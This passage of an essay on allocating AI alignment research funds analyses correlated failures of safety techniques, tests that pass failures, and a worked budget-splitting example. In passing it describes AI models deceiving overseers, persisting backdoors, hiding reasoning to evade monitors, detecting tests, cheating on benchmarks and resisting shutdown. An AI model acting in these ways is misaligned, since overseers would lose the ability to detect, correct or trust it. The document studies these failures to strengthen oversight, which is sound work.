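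The safety tax differs from the other six failure modes because one approach can't make up for it in another. If debate misses collusion between models, representation engineering might still catch it. But if debate is too expensive to use, the low cost of representation engineering doesn't help, and the developer is left with representation engineering alone, which early deception can defeat.

The overlap between RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is the most convincing part of the analysis, because it follows from how the techniques work. All three depend on feedback about a model's outputs, so a model that only pretends to be aligned could get good feedback from each. Dung and Mai cite some experimental support from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. It tested models with a backdoor, a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. RLHF,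 training on good answers and training on adversarial examples together failed to remove it. The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so the study shows that several methods can fail together but not how often they would.

### What ten layers of protection are worth

Dung and Mai care about overlap because many researchers no longer expect any one technique to guarantee safety and hope instead to use several at once, so that one catches what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power plants rely on it.

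Dung and Mai illustrate the idea with ten techniques that each have a 0.1 chance of failing. A catastrophe requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, so the other nine techniques add no protection. In that case, a single technique with a 0.01 chance of failing would be ten times safer than all ten together.

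Reality probably lies between these extremes, but even a little correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose each of the ten techniques has a 0.1 chance of failing in total. This includes a 0.01 chance of some condition that defeats all ten, such as a model that has learned to deceive its overseers. Without that condition, they fail independently. The correlation between any two failures is then only about 0.09, but the chance that all ten fail is about 0.01, a hundred million times higher than if they were fully independent.

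In this example, the chance that all the techniques fail together is 1.8 per cent with two techniques, 1.07 per cent with three and 1 per cent with ten. An eleventh of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, while an unrelated technique that failed half the time would cut it to 0.5 per cent. As with research approaches that share an assumption, the value of adding another technique depends mostly on whether it can work when the others can't.

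Independent safeguards also protect less well against an opponent than against accidents. If three independent safeguards each miss a tenth of harmful actions, one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. But a system that could make a thousand different attempts without anyone stopping it would have a 63 per cent chance of getting past all three at least once.

### Research programmes and finished safeguards

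Alignment approaches can be correlated in two ways, which funders should consider separately. Research programmes may succeed or fail together at producing usable safeguards, and finished safeguards may miss the same dangerous behaviour. Most of the failure modes Dung and Mai discuss concern finished safeguards.

Two research projects can succeed or fail independently and still produce methods that fail together. For example, two teams might build monitors in quite different ways, but if both monitors read a model's written reasoning, a model that hid its real reasoning could evade both. Conversely, debate and representation engineering might both fail as research projects because researchers lost access to the best models, but if both succeeded, the resulting methods would have mostly different weaknesses.

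Finished safeguards can be used together, so the value of each depends on what the others miss. The models of research programmes in the earlier sections usually assumed instead that only the best result counts. Suppose safeguard A misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions, B misses 12 per cent and C misses 30 per cent. A funder who wanted only the best safeguard would choose A and drop the others. But B catches only a tenth of what A misses, while C catches 70 per cent of it. C is therefore the best safeguard to add to A, even though it is the worst on its own, because A and C together miss 3 per cent of dangerous actions, while A and B together miss 9 per cent.

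This also changes what research is worth after the first success. Suppose each dangerous action that gets through causes a loss of 1,000. The expected loss per action is 100 with A alone and 30 with both A and C. If research on C has a 0.5 chance of success, it is worth 35 per action, but it would be worth nothing if only the best result counted.

Each added safeguard costs money to run and may raise false alarms. Some techniques may be incompatible. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering fit together easily. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, which isn't how companies train models now. Scientist AI would need new designs and training methods, although once built, it could check the actions of an ordinary AI system.

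So developers may still have to choose one of the incompatible ways of building a model, and then add whatever safeguards work with it. A method they don't choose can still be useful as a backup. Dung and Mai give the example of a training method that makes models less likely to resist being shut down, which developers could switch to if such resistance became a serious problem.

### Is the field too uniform?

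In *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017), Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that because work on future AI systems is unavoidably speculative, research teams should start from different assumptions, so that at least some of those assumptions turn out to be right. Nine years later, Dung and Mai argued more specifically that future effort should favor techniques whose failures are likely to be uncorrelated with those of the leading techniques, often even when they are less reliable than the leading ones.

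The case looks strong given how much the largest agenda, iterative alignment, assumes. Arb Research lists about a dozen of its assumptions, including that progress will be fairly smooth, that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and that they think in roughly human concepts. If the agenda needed twelve assumptions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be 54 per cent. It probably doesn't need all of them, and some are likely to be true or false together, so the real figure could be much higher.

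Supporters of current methods can reply that those methods deserve most of the effort because researchers can test them on current systems. In interpretability, for example, many researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, would help with practical safety tasks. A Google DeepMind team tested this, got negative results and gave the work a lower priority in 2025. A purely theoretical agenda can continue for years without such clear feedback.

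Tests on current systems can also uncover weaknesses that many techniques share. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by experimenting on existing models, and Arb Research lists 17 pieces of work on it from 2025. Researchers soon had a possible remedy, inoculation prompting, in which they ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the bad behaviour is less likely to spread.

But this reply is weakest for the failures that would matter most. Nobody can find out how a safeguard will perform after a sudden jump in ability until the jump happens, and a model that is good at pretending to be aligned will pass the tests. Adding a second AI overseer could also help less with each new generation of models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that the mistakes of different language models become more similar as the models become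 more capable.

The advantages of testing justify keeping most researchers on current methods, but they don't justify leaving so few on the alternatives. By Arb Research's estimates, moving 20 people from iterative alignment to Scientist AI would at least triple the number working on Scientist AI and shrink the iterative alignment group by less than 4 per cent. The move might still not be worthwhile, because Scientist AI may have little chance of working and the 20 people may have the wrong skills.

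A philanthropic funder controls only its own spending and can't reassign company staff. Companies will probably keep paying for RLHF whatever the funder decides, because RLHF makes their products better.

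## Dividing an alignment budget: a worked example

This example applies the models to an alignment funder with ten units of effort to divide. Each unit funds one team to develop one approach. The approaches belong to three families of agendas, and each family rests on its own assumption.

- Feedback agendas assume that judging a model's outputs will still keep it safe when it is far more capable (probability 0.5).
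- Inspection agendas assume that researchers can find dangerous patterns inside a model (0.3).
- Redesign agendas assume that developers can build useful AI that has no goals of its own (0.15).

These probabilities are invented and are not estimates. In this example, the three assumptions are independent of one another, and each unit has an independent 0.4 chance of success if its family's assumption holds.

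If the funder puts a units into feedback, b into inspection and c into redesign, the chance that at least one approach works is

1 − [1 − 0.5(1 − 0.6^a)] × [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.6^b)] × [1 − 0.15(1 − 0.6^c)].

Each square bracket is the chance that a whole family fails.

| Feedback | Inspection | Redesign | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.607 |
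| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.613 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.627 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.619 |

The planner chooses a 5/3/2 split, which can be found by giving each unit in turn to the family where it adds the most. Redesign gets its first unit only on the seventh turn, so a planner with six units would give it nothing.

Researchers who choose for themselves end up with seven on feedback, three on inspection and none on redesign. This assumes, as Hopenhayn and Squintani do, that researchers in the same family share its credit equally, and that a successful family earns the same credit whether or not another family also succeeds. Each feedback researcher can then expect 0.069 of a family's credit. They would get 0.065 by moving to inspection and 0.060 by moving to redesign, so nobody moves. But the seventh feedback researcher adds only 0.007 to the chance of success, and would add 0.024 by working on redesign.

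Most of the gain comes from funding a second family. Going from 10/0/0 to 7/3/0 adds 0.110, and moving from there to the planner's split adds only another 0.020. Moving just one unit out of feedback adds 0.059. Even a funder who ignored the probabilities and divided the money almost equally would reach 0.619.

The best split includes redesign only if its assumption has more than about a 0.07 chance of holding. At 0.05, for example, the best split is 6/4/0. But a wrong estimate lowers the chance of success only slightly. Giving redesign two units when the true chance is 0.05 lowers the chance of success from 0.613 to 0.601, and leaving redesign out when the true chance is 0.15 lowers it from 0.627 to 0.613.

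A real funder also has to account for what others already fund. Suppose the field has settled at 7/3/0 and a philanthropist arrives with three more units. Spending all three on feedback would raise the chance of success from 0.607 to 0.615. Putting two into redesign and one into inspection would raise it to 0.657. The philanthropist's own grants would then include nothing for the most promising family, but the field's portfolio would be better.

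### When a test can pass a failure

The example has so far assumed that the funder recognises every success. Alignment departs furthest from the models here, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Nobody can safely put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and judge how relevant it is. Later work exposes such misjudgements in most sciences, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has deployed a dangerous system.

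To see how this affects the case for parallel work, suppose that each approach independently works with probability 0.2. A test passes every approach that works, but it also passes 10 per cent of those that don't. The funder adopts an approach that passes, choosing at random if several do.

With one approach, the chance of adopting a failure is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. With ten approaches, each passes with probability 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 0.963. Of the approaches that pass, 0.08/0.28, or two in seven, are failures. The funder therefore adopts a failure with probability 0.963 × 2/7, or about 0.275.

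| Approaches | Share of failures that pass | Adopts one that works | Adopts a failure | Adopts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 10% | 71.3% | 28.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 78.0% | 15.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 2% | 65.2% | 5.2% | 29.6% |

An approach that passes the test is no less reliable when ten are tested, but the funder then nearly always finds something to adopt. Whether this is good depends on how much harm a false success does. If a real success is worth 100 and adopting a failure means a loss of less than 250, extra approaches help. Above 250 they do harm, and the funder should adopt nothing based on this test. The size of the loss depends on what developers would do otherwise. If they would deploy the system anyway, a false success changes little, but if they would have waited, it could cause the catastrophe that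 the research was meant to prevent.

Better tests are therefore often worth more than extra approaches. Going from ten approaches to twenty barely changes the result, while halving the test's error rate makes a real success more likely and a false success much less likely. Suppose the funder could cut the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent by spending half the research budget on evaluation. The chance of a real success would fall by 3.6 percentage points, and the chance of a false success would fall by 22. This is worthwhile if a false success does at least a sixth as much harm as a real success does good.

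Drug research offers a parallel. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery and finds that small improvements in a screening test could matter more than enormous improvements in speed. When good drugs are rare, raising the correlation between test results and patient outcomes by 0.1 could make up for screening a tenth or even a hundredth as many candidates.

A weak test is also less reliable for long shots, because a long shot that passes is more likely to be a failure. In the ten-unit example, a feedback approach has a 0.2 chance of working and a redesign approach has a 0.06 chance. If each passes the 10 per cent test, the chance that it is a failure is 29 per cent for the feedback approach and 61 per cent for the redesign approach. A funder who backs unusual agendas should therefore expect to spend more on checking them.

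### How good are the tests?

Current tests for hidden misbehaviour miss much of it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose them. An AI investigator that could only talk to the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. Adding the best of the other tools tested raised this to 58 per cent.

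If 42 per cent of failures passed the test, a funder with ten approaches would adopt a failure 63 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one would probably find more, but this one had ten guesses and knew there was something to find.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that this may be unavoidable for some dangers, because the high-stakes tasks that would reveal them are rare in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

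Using several tests helps, as long as they make different mistakes. If a second, independent test also passed 10 per cent of failures, only 1 per cent of failures would pass both, and the funder with ten approaches would adopt a failure 3.5 per cent of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues found some support for mixing tests. Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool, made their investigator slightly worse overall, but it spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them.

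Funders should also reserve one test for judging the winning method. Chen and colleagues warn that the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. They chose among the leading methods with a benchmark that the AI agents had never seen, then judged the winner with an audit they had not used to choose it.

### Deadlines, team size and senior researchers

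A short deadline favours spreading across the approaches that could be ready in time, because the funder can't wait for one to fail before starting another. But if some agendas are slow, it favours concentrating on the others. In the example, one redesign unit has a 0.06 chance of working and is worth funding as long as that chance is above about 0.029. Halving the redesign family's chance of being ready in time would lower the 0.06 to 0.03, making even a single unit barely worth funding. A short deadline most weakens the case for work that would become useful only after today's methods are replaced, like the neglected technologies in Acemoglu's model.

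Deadlines may be very short. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites forecasts with a median of 9 to 18 months between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. In Gan's model of one AI company, early safety work protects against every later danger, so the company should do much of it at the start. With a steady share of computing power for safety, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario is 57.7 per cent. Shifting that effort earlier, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51.0 per cent. The model treats safety research as a single activity, so it can't be used to decide which agendas to fund. But doing the work early leaves less time to try agendas one after another, which is another reason to run several at once.

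A minimum team size favours concentrating the budget on fewer families, but it lowers the chance of success only slightly until the funder can support just one. Suppose a family produces nothing unless it gets some minimum number of units. With a minimum of three, the best split is 4/3/3, and the chance of success falls from 0.627 to 0.619. It is 0.613 with a minimum of four and 0.610 with a minimum of five. With a minimum of six, the funder can support only one family, and the chance drops to 0.497. The funder should therefore drop the least promising families first and keep a second one as long as the budget can support two.

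Research on team size suggests that these minimums are small. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that earlier studies put the critical mass of a research group at around five to eight people, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, conclude that a field does better when funders support medium-sized groups over large ones. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 papers and found that most of the empirical studies showed returns levelling off or declining once grants passed a certain size. About half of the papers covered medical research, and the threshold may be higher for alignment work that needs huge amounts of computing.

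OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the Alignment Project's grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million. A £50,000 grant wouldn't pay for a group of five for long, but it could let an existing group try something new.

Money also can't quickly produce people able to lead a research agenda. Many AI safety organisations have more promising junior applicants than their senior researchers can supervise. Every new family needs a leader, so this shortage favours concentrating the budget for now, though how strongly depends on how well leaders can switch between families. In the example, a redesign unit is still worth funding if the people on it are about half as effective as they would be elsewhere, with a 0.19 chance of success instead of 0.4 when the assumption holds. A specialist who would be less effective than that is more useful in their current family.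 Over several years, a funder can ease the shortage by recruiting senior people from other fields or by paying current leaders to train successors.

### Agendas that help or hinder each other

The example treats the three families as alternatives, but some may be parts of one solution. Dung and Mai, for instance, want to combine debate with representation engineering. Suppose that safety requires a success in both feedback and inspection. Putting all ten units into feedback would then achieve nothing, while a 7/3/0 split would give a 0.114 chance of success and a 5/5/0 split would give 0.128, the highest possible. The best split is even, although the feedback assumption is more likely to hold, because the chance that both assumptions hold is the same however the funder divides the units. Complementary agendas therefore favour a more even split than alternatives do, but only across the parts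 that the solution needs, which here excludes redesign.

Agendas can also work against each other. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that researchers use "alignment" for different aims, and that work promoting one can set back another. They trace the conflicts partly to different views of where the danger lies. For example, a method that makes a model obey its user more reliably would reassure someone who fears a disobedient AI but alarm someone who fears a malicious user. Funding two conflicting agendas can waste money, so a funder has to decide which danger worries it more.

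### Side-effects on AI capabilities

Some alignment research also makes AI systems more powerful, which could bring the danger closer. Suppose each unit spent on feedback does harm equivalent to losing one percentage point of the chance of success, and the other families do none. The best split then moves from 5/3/2 to 4/4/2. Side-effects are a reason to spread the budget when they are worst in the most popular family, which may well be the case if companies prefer safety methods that improve their products. If an unusual agenda had the worst side-effects, they would be a reason to concentrate the budget.

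It is hard to tell which case applies. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for separating the safety value of interpretability research from its effect on capabilities, and that funders allocate money without measuring this.

Gan's model suggests that it would be valuable to find out whether safety work also speeds up capability research. In one version, a planner who has to fix the company's split in advance could end up with a chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed planner would. Knowing whether safety work has this side effect would eliminate the difference, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce it at all. The information is valuable because safety work that also advances capabilities delays progress less, not because the side effect is so harmful.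 A planner who knew about it could therefore devote more of the company's resources to safety.

### Cheap AI research labour

Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an AI research agent, not counting the computing for its experiments, and $150 an hour for human researchers. Cheaper labour would let the funder in the example buy more units of work, which favours a more even split. With 20 units, the best split would be 8/7/5, which is more even than 5/3/2, and the chance of success would be 0.690. Doubling the budget to 40 units would raise that chance only to 0.702, because it can't exceed 0.7025, the chance that at least one of the three assumptions holds. Adding a fourth family whose assumption had only a 0.1 chance of holding would raise the limit to 0.732, so once the budget is large, new assumptions are more valuable than more work on the old ones.

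Two things limit this. Research agents tend to pursue the same few ideas, so 40 units of AI labour may produce far fewer than 40 independent attempts. Agents also produce many more results to check. They did well in Chen and colleagues' study because the problems already had public benchmarks, but the team still had to exclude 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs for cheating. On problems without a good test, cheap labour mostly produces more results that could be mistaken for successes, so the money it saves should go to evaluation.

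### A checklist for funders

1. Name the problem, and the date by which a solution would have to be ready.
2. Group the agendas that share an assumption. If there is only one group, finding a second comes before everything else.
3. Count what companies, governments and other funders already support in each group.
4. Give the next grant to the group where it adds most to that total. Krakovna valued the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for this reason, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.
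5. Ask who will judge whether the approach worked, and how often their test passes a failure. Planting known failures, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, is one way to find out. If nobody can answer, fund the test first.
6. Decide what a false success would cost, and set the standard for adopting an approach accordingly.
7. Check that each group has a capable leader and enough money to produce a result.
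8. Ask whether the agenda needs another one to succeed, would undermine another one, or would speed up AI capabilities.
9. Agree in advance which result would end the funding, and set a date for going through the list again.

The fourth step needs only rough probabilities. In the example, large errors in them made the result one or two percentage points worse, while overlooking that all ten units shared an assumption made it thirteen points worse.

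### Diverse in name only

A portfolio can have many grantees and agendas and still amount to one bet. These are some of the signs:

- Teams with different methods would all give up after the same experimental result.
- Every project relies on the same test, and all of them pass it.
- The same few senior researchers supervise the projects, review them and advise the funder.
- One AI model proposed the ideas, ran the experiments or wrote the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to share more errors than human research, because the agents have the same training.
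- Many papers reach the same reassuring conclusion from one theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers suggesting that a model is safe, all of which assume the same account of how AI agents behave. Counting them as ten independent pieces of evidence would make the model look much safer than it is.
- The unusual agendas have only token grants.

Different research agendas can still depend on one source of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspects that several of the field's main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, such a fall could stop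 grants to different agendas all at once.

One person he consulted replied that safety funding might be worth much less in such a world. That would be reassuring if the crash came from slower AI progress. But a company can also lose its value because a rival overtakes it or a government shuts it down, and the danger would then remain after the money was gone. A funder can protect against this by keeping some reserves in assets that don't depend on AI.
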